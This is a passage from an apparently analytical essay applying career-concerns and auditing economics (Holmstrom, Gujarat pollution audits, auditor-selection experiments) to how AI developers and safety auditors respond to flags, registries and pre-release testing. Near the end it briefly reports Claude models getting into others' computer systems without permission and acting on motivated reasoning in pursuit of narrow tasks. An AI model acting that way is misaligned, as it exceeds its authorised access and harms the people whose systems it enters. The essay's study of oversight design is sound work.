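The second half of Holmstrom's paper is about risk. A manager picks a firm's investment projects. Nobody knows whether the manager is talented, but talented managers' projects succeed more often, so each project's result is evidence about the manager's talent.

Let η be the probability that the manager is talented, as everyone sees it before the project. A project succeeds with probability I_T if the manager is talented and I_N if not, so its overall chance of success is p = η·I_T + (1 − η)·I_N. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the manager is talented becomes

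η·I_T/p after a success, and η·(1 − I_T)/(1 − p) after a failure.

The average of the two, with weight p on the first and 1 − p on the second, is η again. A success raises the manager's reputation and a failure lowers it, but on average it does not change. This holds for any test, however hard, as long as the audience interprets the result correctly.

If pay rises in proportion to reputation, a risk-neutral manager doesn't care which project is chosen and might as well propose the one the firm likes best. A risk-averse manager would rather not invest at all, because investing makes their reputation riskier without raising it on average. They can say that no good projects came up, and the firm can't check.

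The firm cares about how much money a project might make, but the manager cares about how much the result will reveal, and so prefers projects that could fail for reasons outside anyone's control. A developer in the manager's position would prefer safety methods whose failures nobody could blame on it.

A fixed salary doesn't solve this, because other firms would bid for a manager who had done well. Holmstrom tentatively suggests stock options, which let the manager share in the gains but not the losses.

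The problem gets worse if the manager knows something about the project that the firm can't verify. In Holmstrom's second example, a project gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. It succeeds half the time under an untalented manager and with probability s under a talented one. Only the manager sees s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The firm benefits on average from any project with s above 1/2.

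Suppose the firm expects managers to invest whenever s is above 1/2. The average s among the projects it sees is then 3/4, and the firm judges results against that average. A manager whose project has an s of 0.6 is more likely to fail than the firm thinks, so investing would hurt the manager's reputation on average. Managers therefore invest only when s is at least 3/4. Once the firm realises this, it expects an average of 7/8, so managers reject projects below 7/8 too. This continues until nobody invests, even though the managers are risk-neutral. Holmstrom compares this result to George Akerlof's "lemons" model, in which the market collapses because buyers can't judge quality.

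A developer usually knows much more than its customers about how promising a new safety method is. If outside auditors can verify that the developer had good reasons to try the method, customers can judge the result in light of the method's actual chance of success, and experimentation doesn't collapse. A pre-deployment audit could do this if it examines the case for the method as well as the finished model.

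Holmstrom lists reasons why the problem might be milder in practice. Very high reputations may bring disproportionately large rewards, which makes taking risks more attractive. Managers may also know that they are better than people think and take risks to prove it, which would make risk-taking a sign of talent.

### A flag in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer is considering a new safety method, and the audience thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the developer is able. With the new method, an able developer's model has a 90 percent chance of getting through its first year without a failure, and a less able developer's model has a 60 percent chance. A registry flags every failure.

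The chance of a failure is 25 percent. A flag lowers the audience's belief to 0.2, and a clean year raises it to 0.6. The average belief is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, so public flagging does not lower the audience's belief on average.

This holds only if the audience gives credit for a clean year. Uneventful years don't make the news, so some audiences may pay attention only to flags. The belief then stays at 0.5 after a clean year and falls to 0.2 after a flag, for an average of 0.425. With such an audience, even a risk-neutral developer has a reason to avoid the test.

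Rewards can also be uneven. Suppose customers give proper weight to the audience's beliefs but cancel their contracts with any developer they rate below 0.4. The developer already has the contracts, so it gains nothing from a clean year but loses them all if it is flagged. The new method now carries a 25 percent risk of losing the contracts.

Whether the developer avoids the new method also depends on the alternative. Suppose the standard method fails 40 percent of the time no matter who uses it. It is clearly worse than the new method, but its failures are not evidence of the developer's ability. If customers know which method the developer used, a flag leaves their belief at 0.5 and the developer keeps its contracts. The developer can therefore protect its reputation by using the method that fails more often.

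A developer that customers initially rate at 0.35 makes the opposite choice. It has no contracts, and the standard method can't win it any. The new method gives it a 70.5 percent chance of a clean year, which would raise its rating to 0.45 and bring in customers. The flag can therefore encourage a struggling developer to experiment, even though it makes an established one cautious. A developer rated at 0.8 can also experiment without losing its customers, since a failure would only lower its rating to 0.5.

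So a flag suppresses a new safety method under a fairly specific set of conditions:

- The developer would lose more from a flag than it would gain from a clean record, either because its rewards are uneven or because the audience ignores clean records.
- It has an alternative that would reveal less about its ability.
- It can't find and fix most failures before anyone else sees them.
- The new method's other benefits to the developer are too small to make up for the risk.

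The flag's permanence matters less than it might seem. If ability is fixed, a rational audience remembers old failures anyway and weighs them against later successes. In the example, three clean releases after a flag bring the belief from 0.2 back up to 0.46. But customers who have left may never look at those releases. If ability changes, an old flag should count for less each year, but people may still count it in full if it has no date or expiry. A dated flag that drops off the register after some years would do less damage.

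### What testing before release changes

Now suppose that auditors test the model before release, tell only the developer what they find, and catch 60 percent of the failures that would otherwise have happened. The developer fixes those, which lowers the chance of a flag, and of losing the contracts, from 25 to 10 percent. A pre-deployment test can therefore encourage experimentation, because the developer learns that its new method doesn't work while it can still fix the problem.

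If the auditors publish their findings, most of this protection disappears. A failure they catch is just as strong a sign of low ability as one users run into, so the belief still falls to 0.2. The developer now has a 15 percent chance of losing its contracts before release and a 10 percent chance of losing them afterwards, which adds up to the original 25 percent.

Customers might be more forgiving of a problem the developer found itself, because finding it takes skill. But the difference in skill would have to be large. In the example, able developers would need to catch their failures about 2.7 times as often as less able ones for a caught failure to leave the belief at 0.4.

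Publishing less also weakens the incentive to prevent failures, though, because developers work harder when they fear a bad public result. To include effort, suppose that a developer can prevent a share e of its failures at a cost of e²/2, and that the contracts are worth 1. The new method also gives each developer some private benefit, perhaps a model that is cheaper to run, and this benefit is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across developers. Developers that don't think the new method is worth the risk use the standard one.

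| Rule | Developers using the new method | Share of failures their effort prevents | Models that fail after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, no test | 100% | 0 | 25.0% |
| Flag only | 78% | 0.25 | 23.4% |
| Private test, no flag | 100% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Private test and flag | 91% | 0.10 | 9.7% |
| Public test and flag | 78% | 0.25 | 9.4% |

A public flag after release reduces experimentation but raises effort. Without the flag, every developer tries the new method and puts no effort into it, because nobody will find out the result. With the flag, 22 percent of developers return to the standard method, and the rest put in enough effort to prevent a quarter of their failures.

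In this example, the extra effort slightly outweighs the lost experimentation, but this depends on how often the standard method fails. If it failed more than 47 percent of the time, the flag alone would lead to more failures than no flag. Above 46 percent, private testing with a flag would beat public testing with a flag.

The calculation also leaves out much of the value of experiments, which is what other developers learn from them. A method that fails today may work after two more attempts, and everyone can then copy it. This is a reason to protect experimentation more than the table indicates. Auditors could publish the technical details of the problems they catch without naming the developer, which would spread the lessons but remove developers' reputational incentive to work on safety.

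### When an outside report arrives

The closest published theory on flags is in a pair of working papers about expert advice. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who repeatedly recommends a risky or safe course to people who then choose how much effort to put into it. The main example is a surgeon recommending either an operation or more conservative care. If the surgeon is highly respected, the patient and medical team follow instructions carefully. A failure is then more damaging because nobody can blame it on a lack of effort. In their model, respected experts therefore need stronger evidence before they recommend the risky course.

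An appendix adds outside reports on the expert, which can arrive either after the recommendation but before the others choose their effort, or after the outcome. The appendix's example of the later kind is "a post-hoc audit or registry flag".

An early report encourages risky recommendations if it reveals at least as much about the expert's ability after a risky recommendation as after a safe one, because people can adjust their effort to the report. With quadratic costs, they choose an effort equal to their belief that the project is sound, and the chance of success is that belief squared. Without a report, a belief of 0.5 gives a 25 percent chance of success. If a report moves the belief to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, the average chance of success rises to 29 percent, because people put more effort into projects that are more likely to be sound.

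A late report can't affect effort, so only its information matters. It discourages risk-taking if it reveals more about experts who play safe than about those who take risks. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that a late report encourages risk-taking if it reveals more about the experts who take risks. So even in this model, timing alone doesn't determine whether a flag discourages experimentation.

These results are hard to apply to AI developers because the expert has the reputation, but the people who carry out the expert's advice make the effort. The AI equivalent would be customers who put more work into a model after a good audit. That doesn't imply that the developer works harder, and in the career-concerns model an early audit of ability makes the developer work less.

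The other feature is that reputation becomes more valuable the more of it the expert has. Such an expert likes to be tested, because a rise in reputation is worth more than an equal fall, so a late report about risky projects makes those projects more attractive. The reverse holds for a developer with contracts to lose, which loses more from a fall in reputation than it gains from an equal rise. A flag that reveals a lot about new methods discourages it from using them. But if the flag reveals an established developer's ability equally clearly whichever method it uses, the standard method no longer protects its reputation, and it might as well use the better method.

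The paper's outline of the proof that respected experts are cautious mistakenly treats a convex value of reputation as having diminishing returns, when convexity means increasing returns. In a later version, Lukyanov and Vlasova assume diminishing returns from the start and prove that caring more about reputation never leads an expert to put forward more projects, and may lead the expert to put forward fewer.

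The later version also shows how an able expert can be permanently underrated. When an expert's reputation falls far enough, they stop putting projects forward, so nobody learns anything more about them and their reputation never recovers. Experts of low ability always reach this point eventually, but those of high ability may too.

In the flag example, a failure on any of the first three releases takes a developer below 0.4. If a developer that falls below 0.4 loses its customers and stops trying new methods, an able developer has a 27 percent chance of this happening by its third release. Lukyanov and Vlasova also construct a case in which a success ends the experiments, because it raises the expert's reputation to a level where the expert suddenly has a lot to lose.

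*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes a subtler way to avoid a test. A technical adviser warns that projects are difficult. A team can use the standard procedure, which shows whether the warning was right, or a more expensive one that succeeds either way and so reveals little. Teams learn the standard procedure by watching the previous team use it. After a result improves the adviser's reputation, the adviser holds back the next project. The following team then has no one to learn from, so it chooses the expensive procedure and the adviser avoids a revealing test.

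Heavy filters on an AI model could play a similar role. They may keep the public safe, but they also hide whether the underlying training worked. In Lashkery and Lukyanov's model, occasional outside reviews eventually end the adviser's protection, though this can take a long time. They use a numerical example to prove only that such behaviour is possible, and don't estimate how common it is.

### Paying for success

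A simpler model suggests a remedy. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert sees some evidence about a risky project and recommends it only if its chance of success is at least

L/(G + b + L)

where L is the reputational loss from a failure, G is the gain from a success and b is a bonus paid only for success.

In the flag example, G is 0.1 and L is 0.3, so the developer would want at least a 75 percent chance of success. A bonus worth 0.1 lowers this to 60 percent, if beliefs after each result stay the same. When the audience ignores clean records, G is zero and the developer wants to be certain of success. The same bonus then lowers the requirement to 75 percent. A registry could offer a similar bonus by recording successful new safety methods as well as failures, although a website entry may not be worth much to a developer.

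The formula also shows why a good reputation can make people cautious. If the audience rates a developer at 0.8, a success raises that rating by only 0.06, while a failure still lowers it by 0.3, so the required chance of success rises to 84 percent. Lukyanov and Vlasova derive this pattern by assuming that, as reputation grows, the harm from a failure increases relative to the benefit of a success. A developer that worries only about losing a contract if its rating falls below 0.4 doesn't meet this condition, and becomes more willing to take risks as its rating rises further above 0.4.

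### A result that seems to favour flags

Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, concludes that making failures more visible makes people with high reputations less cautious, which seems to favor a registry. His main example is Registered Reports, a format in which a journal accepts a study based on its question and methods before anyone knows the results, so studies that find nothing also get published. He predicts that well-known scientists will take on riskier projects and that a smaller share of those projects will succeed.

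The result depends on what happens to a failure that nobody sees. In the model, an outcome stays on the record with some probability, and the expert's payoff from a risky project is

p·σ₁·V(π⁺) + (1 − p)·σ₀·V(π⁻)

where p is the chance of success, σ₁ and σ₀ are the chances that a success and a failure survive, V is the value of reputation, and π⁺ and π⁻ are the reputations that follow. A failure that doesn't survive therefore earns the expert nothing at all. If V is simply the audience's belief and successes always survive, the numbers from the flag example give a payoff of 0.45 when failures disappear and 0.50 when they are all visible. Visibility helps because a damaged reputation is better than none.

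This is a reasonable description of science, where an unpublished study adds nothing to a career, but it fits deployed AI models poorly. A developer whose model fails unnoticed keeps its reputation and its customers. Publicizing the failure then does not benefit a developer that cares only about its average reputation, and it harms one with contracts at stake. Lukyanov suggests that the approach could extend to the disclosure of security incidents, but the payoff from a hidden failure would have to change, which could reverse the result.

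The model might fit the researchers inside an AI company better than the company itself. A safety researcher who spends a year on a failed method and can't publish the result has little to show for the year. Publishing failed methods could make such researchers more willing to experiment, even while public flags on failed products make their employer more careful.

Lukyanov also shows that reputation alone needn't cause caution. If playing safe reveals nothing about ability, and successes and failures are equally visible, an expert whose rewards rise in proportion to reputation is indifferent to risk, as in Holmstrom's model. He also claims that with increasing returns to reputation, people become more willing to take risks as their reputation rises, but this doesn't follow. If the value of reputation is its square, the gain from a risky project equals the variance of the updated reputation.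 That variance is zero both for someone everybody considers incompetent and for someone everybody considers competent, so the gain must fall over some range as reputation rises.

### Withdrawing a model and looking for faults

A flag can also affect what a developer does once it suspects that an experiment has failed. Halac and Kremer (2020), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study a manager who learns privately about a project and may delay quitting because quitting looks like an admission of failure. For example, a banker may keep renewing a bad loan. When managers learn from bad news, such as a default, they find that this distortion tends to be larger for projects that people expected to be good.

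AI developers also learn about a released model mostly from bad news. By this reasoning, they might be slowest to withdraw the models with the most impressive launches, which may have the most users.

Suppose a developer privately notices a flaw and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that outsiders will find it. If the registry treats a withdrawal like any other failure, withdrawing the model costs the developer its contracts for certain, while waiting costs them with a probability of 30 percent. Reputation then favours waiting. If a voluntary withdrawal did only a fifth as much damage as a flag, reputation would favour withdrawing. (This leaves out legal liability and the developer's own wish not to hurt anyone, both of which are reasons to act sooner.)

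The same numbers apply to searching for faults. A search that is sure to find the flaw raises the chance of a flag from 30 to 100 percent if the developer's own reports lead to flags, but lowers it to zero if developers avoid a flag by promptly reporting and fixing the flaw. The American aviation reporting system works on a similar principle.

The wording of the rule therefore matters more for searching than for the other two choices. Developers have a strong reason to look for faults if the registry flags only failures first reported by outsiders, but a reason to avoid looking if it flags every failure. The exemption for self-reported failures has to be narrow, however, or a developer could release a carelessly built model, report its faults one at a time and never receive a flag.

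### Surgeons and scientists

The best-known field evidence on public marks for bad outcomes comes from heart surgery. Around 1990, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared.

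Dranove and colleagues found that doctors and hospitals became more selective under the report cards and operated on healthier patients. The report cards also improved the matching of patients with hospitals, which was one of their purposes. But spending rose and patients did worse overall, especially the sickest ones, so the researchers concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

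The published death rates were already adjusted for how ill the patients were. But surgeons can see risks that no formula includes, so they can still improve their scores by turning away patients who look sicker than their records indicate. Adjusting for risk would be even harder in an AI registry, because nobody has a good formula for how risky a model or its users are. A developer that supplies hospitals or tries an ambitious new safeguard could collect more flags than one that sells a chatbot for writing birthday cards, even if it is much more competent.

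This is strong evidence that professionals respond to public marks by avoiding hard cases. It is less direct evidence on whether they avoid new methods, since a surgeon who turns away a sick patient isn't refusing to try a new method. It also covers the short run, before hospitals and patients had much time to adapt.

Scientific publishing provides some evidence for the more optimistic view. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Failed hypotheses appear in print much more often when journals promise to publish a study whatever it finds.

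That fits Lukyanov's prediction that more failures will stay on the record, and perhaps also his prediction that scientists will test riskier ideas. But the comparison can't separate the two, because scientists may have been testing the same ideas all along without publishing the failures. Scientists who choose Registered Reports may also differ from those who don't.

The surgeons faced a penalty for a bad result and could avoid it by refusing the case. The scientists were guaranteed publication before they knew their results, so even a failure would be published. Developers whose released models can be flagged are in a position much closer to the surgeons'. To bring them closer to the scientists' position, auditors would have to approve a new safety method before the developer tries it, and the registry would have to record that approval next to any later failure.

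## Why the auditor's own incentives depend on timing

The results so far assume that auditors report what they find. But an auditor is also an agent whose effort nobody can see. The public wants accurate reports, while the developer that might hire the auditor again may prefer favourable ones.

An auditor that works before release has to finish by the launch date and sees only what the developer lets it see. The pressure on it is probably greatest if it finds a serious flaw in the last week, because the developer must then either delay the launch or dispute the finding. Once people use the model, they may run into flaws that the auditor missed, and anyone can compare the report with what happened. An auditor that works after release faces less deadline pressure, but its judgment is also tested less, because it can read the incident reports before it writes anything.

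Suppose a lenient report raises the auditor's expected future income by H. Later events expose the leniency with probability e, and exposure costs the auditor R. Honesty then pays only if e·R is greater than H. If H is $300,000 and e is 10 percent, R must exceed $3 million. The flaws behind the worst risks can stay hidden for years, so e may be close to zero for them, in which case the auditor's concern for its reputation does little to protect the public.

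### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors respond to such incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator.

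Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. They skipped them even though the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to measure again. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it, but the engineers found 59 percent of plants above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. About 44 percent of readings actually broke the limit, so the auditors passed roughly two thirds of the violations.

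For a random half of the 473 plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

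Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and by the same rough calculation, auditors passed about one violation in seven. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the average effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

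The reports went to the regulator, so the plants were probably responding to the threat of penalties rather than to concern for their public reputation. But accurate reports also matter for reputation. If an auditor adds ten points to every score, an audience that knows this can subtract them. Gujarat's auditors gave clean and dirty plants much the same reading, so an audience could not have corrected their reports this way.

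Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules.

The experiment didn't vary when audits took place in a plant's life either, but it does show that re-checks have to come soon after the audit. The engineers typically came ten days after the auditor, while the two sets of readings were still comparable. Before release, a second team could repeat a test of an AI model with a similarly short gap, but after a few months of patches it might be testing a rather different system.

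### Choosing auditors and paying them

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, separates the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays, which the Gujarat reform changed together. Social audits examine how responsibly a supplier behaves, for example towards its workers. In the experiment, participants playing auditors saw imperfect evidence about a firm and reported its practices as good or bad. The firm chose and paid the auditor in one version, only paid in another, and did neither in a third. The fee was always 60 tokens, whatever the auditor reported.

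In one study, auditors gave a good report 74 percent of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60 percent when it only paid them, and 64 percent when it did neither. In a second study, the figures were 69, 64 and 62 percent, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. Auditors chosen by the firm in the second study were lenient mainly when the evidence pointed to bad practices, which is when leniency does the most harm. In those cases, they still gave a good report 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 or 21 percent for auditors the firm had not chosen.

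Auditors whom firms chose were no more likely than other auditors to believe that the firm was good, so they don't seem to have fooled themselves. Pensamiento and Valdés think these auditors were returning a favour. Firms also sought lenient auditors. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80 percent of the time ended up with the firm that had first choice in 65 percent of rounds, compared with 34 to 42 percent for stricter auditors.

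Letting the firm choose its auditor therefore made auditors lenient, but letting it pay them did not. This is encouraging for AI, because finding someone else to choose the auditor is much easier than finding someone else to pay. But participants were randomly matched with new partners every round, so no auditor risked losing an old client. The auditors were also given their evidence, so the experiment can't show whether payment affects how hard they look for it.

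### When the auditor's own quality is uncertain

An auditor's reputation also affects how the company under audit behaves. In Marinovic and Szydlowski (2018), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, a manager can manipulate a firm's accounts. The monitor is either reliable, in which case it always catches manipulation, or ordinary, in which case it catches manipulation only if it makes a costly effort. The monitor knows which it is, but others don't. The manager chooses a level of manipulation

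m = (1 − x)(1 − a)

where x is the probability that the monitor is reliable and a is the effort that the manager expects from an ordinary one. If a is 0.2, manipulation is 0.4 when x is 0.5, but only 0.16 when x is 0.8. Manipulation that goes undetected sometimes ends in a public loss, which proves that the monitor isn't reliable.

If effort is moderately burdensome, an ordinary monitor works only when its reputation is neither poor nor excellent. A monitor with a poor reputation has little to lose, while one with an excellent reputation faces little risk because the manager hardly manipulates anything. A famous AI auditor could become careless for the same reason.

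Suppose a regulator knows the monitor's true quality. If the regulator reveals it immediately or on a fixed date, an ordinary monitor will lose its reputation then, no matter how hard it works, so it has less reason to protect that reputation beforehand. Marinovic and Szydlowski show that both policies are worse than revealing nothing.

Revealing the monitor's quality at a random time can be better than silence. If the monitor has a poor reputation, the regulator should expose ordinary monitors at unpredictable times and say nothing about reliable ones. A year without exposure then improves the monitor's reputation. For example, if x, the probability that the monitor is reliable, starts at 30 percent and an ordinary monitor has a 20 percent chance of exposure each year, x rises to 35 percent after a year without news. This moves x towards the range in which the monitor works.

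For a monitor with a fairly high reputation, the regulator should instead confirm only reliable monitors, again at random times. A year without a confirmation then lowers the monitor's reputation, x, from 80 to 76 percent, which keeps an ordinary monitor working for longer. For monitors with the highest reputations, the regulator should stay silent to reward a good record.

Random disclosure still weakens the monitor's incentives somewhat, since an ordinary monitor expects to lose from it. It helps because it keeps reputations in the useful range for longer, though Marinovic and Szydlowski prove this only for low rates of disclosure. In the published version (2023), they say that noisy information, as well as random delay, can help.

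The regulator in the model reveals the quality of the monitor, not what the monitor found, so none of this justifies a random delay in publishing safety flaws. An AI regulator could apply the idea by investigating auditors' past work at unpredictable times, instead of publishing a definitive rating of each auditor every January.

The later model in *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) assumes that even the monitor doesn't know how good it is. Only an able monitor can catch misconduct, and its ability decays unless it invests in maintaining it. Each time misconduct goes undetected, both the company and the monitor become more doubtful of the monitor's ability. The company misbehaves more, and the monitor eventually stops investing.

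Suppose both sides think there is a 50 percent chance that an auditor is able, and an able auditor would catch a given shortcut half the time. After one miss, the chance that the auditor is able falls to 33 percent, and after two it falls to 20 percent. If the gain from the shortcut is a quarter of the penalty the company would expect under an able auditor, a company that thinks only about the present will take the shortcut once that chance is below 25 percent. A more patient company may take it earlier to test the auditor.

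Replacing monitors regularly reduces misconduct in this model, because the company has less to gain from learning about a monitor that will soon leave. Gujarat's three-year limit evidently wasn't enough, though the main problem there was that plants could pick a lenient replacement. Rotation would also be expensive in AI because a new auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems.

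### When no audit appears

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) describes conditions under which it would be a mistake to suspect a developer of hiding something because an expected audit never appeared. In the model, some inspectors lack the capacity to audit often. Others can audit more often if they try, but even they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the firm they audit. A missed audit therefore makes it more likely that the inspector lacks capacity, but it is no evidence about the firm's conduct.

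If μ is the probability that the inspector lacks capacity, q is how often such an inspector audits, and p is the overall chance of an audit, a missed audit changes μ to

μ(1 − q)/(1 − p).

Suppose μ starts at 50 percent, weak inspectors audit 10 percent of the time, and capable ones working at full effort audit 60 percent of the time.

| Missed audits in a row | Chance that the inspector lacks capacity | Chance of an audit next time |
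|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 69% | 25% |
| 2 | 84% | 18% |
| 3 | 92% | 14% |

Suppose also that a firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 5 if caught, and that an audit catches 80 percent of violations. A firm that considers only the current period expects to gain from violating if the chance of an audit is below 21 percent, which happens here after two missed audits. A firm that could also lose future business would comply for longer. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads every firm that responds to incentives to violate, even though capable inspectors try as hard as they can. He calls this a capacity trap. A clean audit can interrupt it by showing that the inspector is able to audit.

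This reasoning holds only if there is a record of which audits took place and the firm can't prevent an audit. AI developers can often refuse access or keep a report private, so the absence of a published report may well be evidence about the developer.

In another illustrative calculation, half of all developers are able. Auditors give favourable reports to 70 percent of able developers and 30 percent of the rest, and developers publish only favourable reports. If everyone knows that every developer was audited, a developer that publishes nothing has a 30 percent chance of being able, down from 50 percent. If only half of developers were audited, and nobody knows which, that chance is 43 percent. Outsiders then can't distinguish developers with bad reports from those that had no audit, so developers have less to fear from a bad result.

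A public list that records each audit when it begins would let outsiders see which audits never led to a published report, without revealing confidential findings. In Illinois, where publication is compulsory, a missing report should be easy to notice once the annual audits start.

### Checking the auditors

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of checking financial auditors. Before 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another's work. A law passed that year created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. In the paper's model, peer reviewers have a private hint about whether an audit failed, and they decide after the audit how thoroughly to check it. Government inspectors have no hint, but they commit to a level of checking before the auditor starts work.

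Auditors work harder if a check is more likely to expose a wrong report. A reviewer who decides whether to check only after seeing the report tends to check too little without a good hint about whether it is wrong, since a clean report usually means that nothing is wrong. The auditor expects this and does less work. Committing to checks in advance solves the problem because the reviewer has to check even when they would rather save the money.

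With both of the model's incentive parameters set to 0.8, an illustrative calculation gives these chances that the auditor catches a bad project:

- 15 percent if the reviewer decides afterwards and has no hint.
- 19 percent if inspectors commit to checks in advance.
- 32 percent if the reviewer decides afterwards and knows for certain whether the audit failed.

In this example, deciding afterwards produces more effort than committing in advance if the reviewer learns the truth more than about 27 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. They also find that commitment becomes more attractive when checks are expensive.

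This suggests that regulators should check AI auditors differently before and after release. Before release, there is little evidence of which audits went wrong, so a regulator should commit to repeating a random share of them, as the engineers did in Gujarat. After release, the regulator can use incident reports to choose which audits to reopen. Both kinds of check need a penalty for the auditor, such as removal from California's new registry. Peer review would be risky in a field this small because reviewers might go easy on firms that will later review them, a possibility Gao and colleagues leave out.

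### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Developers mostly choose their own outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent testers it had worked with, along with the American and British government institutes. Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's published terms, reports that OpenAI pays its assessors with money or subsidised computing power, regardless of the result. OpenAI also reads their drafts before publication, though it says this is only to protect proprietary or risky information.

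There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model, and developers can give those few access without waiting for a law to require it. OpenAI argues that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", and a company that wants to find its mistakes has good reason to hire someone strict. The laboratory experiment suggests that a fixed fee from the developer needn't make an auditor lenient.

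The case against auditing before release is stronger, mainly because the developer chooses the auditor. An auditor that delays one launch may not get access to the next model, even if its fee never depends on its findings. The developer may also influence the method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design evaluations. OpenAI has useful experience, but it also has an interest in what the tests measure.

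The White House accord requires outside auditors but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could therefore approve safety controls it had helped design. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to accept independent reviews of their work. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

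A modest reform would let developers keep paying for audits but have an independent body choose the auditor and set the fee. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because few are qualified and some may already work for a rival. The independent body would also have to resist pressure from developers. It would need to appoint the auditor months before launch, because even an independently chosen auditor has to work to the developer's deadline if it arrives in the last week.

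## How far the reputation model fits AI developers

Even an honest, independent auditor raises safety effort through reputation only if AI developers resemble the agent in Holmstrom's model. That agent has a lasting ability that nobody knows and puts in effort that others can't see. Its audience reads the results correctly and pays more for ability. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits some of these assumptions better than others, and much of it concerns one company, Anthropic, which may not be typical.

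### Uncertain and lasting ability

Like Holmstrom's agent, who doesn't know its own ability, Anthropic has at times known little about its own. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of test runs and reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into other people's computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the search had missed. Staff found it in August because they were gathering records to share with METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

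Anthropic also went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report in which the company rates the risks from its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, as very low, but by August 2026 the company had raised its rating to low. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic became less competent, because more capable models are harder to make safe.

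Still, a developer knows more than its audience does. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version that METR read, the company called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. This gap in knowledge gives a strong developer a reason to invite auditors in, and makes turning them away look bad. That rewards openness but doesn't necessarily increase effort.

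Some weaknesses last from one AI system to the next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the summer's incidents partly on motivated reasoning and on a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in its reports on earlier models.

The job of making models safe is changing quickly, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A team that could make last year's models safe may not manage it with next year's, so old audits go out of date sooner. In Holmstrom's model, this strengthens the incentive to work. In the earlier example with discounting, effort settled at 0.46 when the variance of the shocks to ability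 was a hundredth of the variance of the noise. Doubling the variance of the shocks raises effort to 0.54.

### Hidden effort

Developers have begun to publish figures on their safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of July. Anthropic also promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

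METR was going to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

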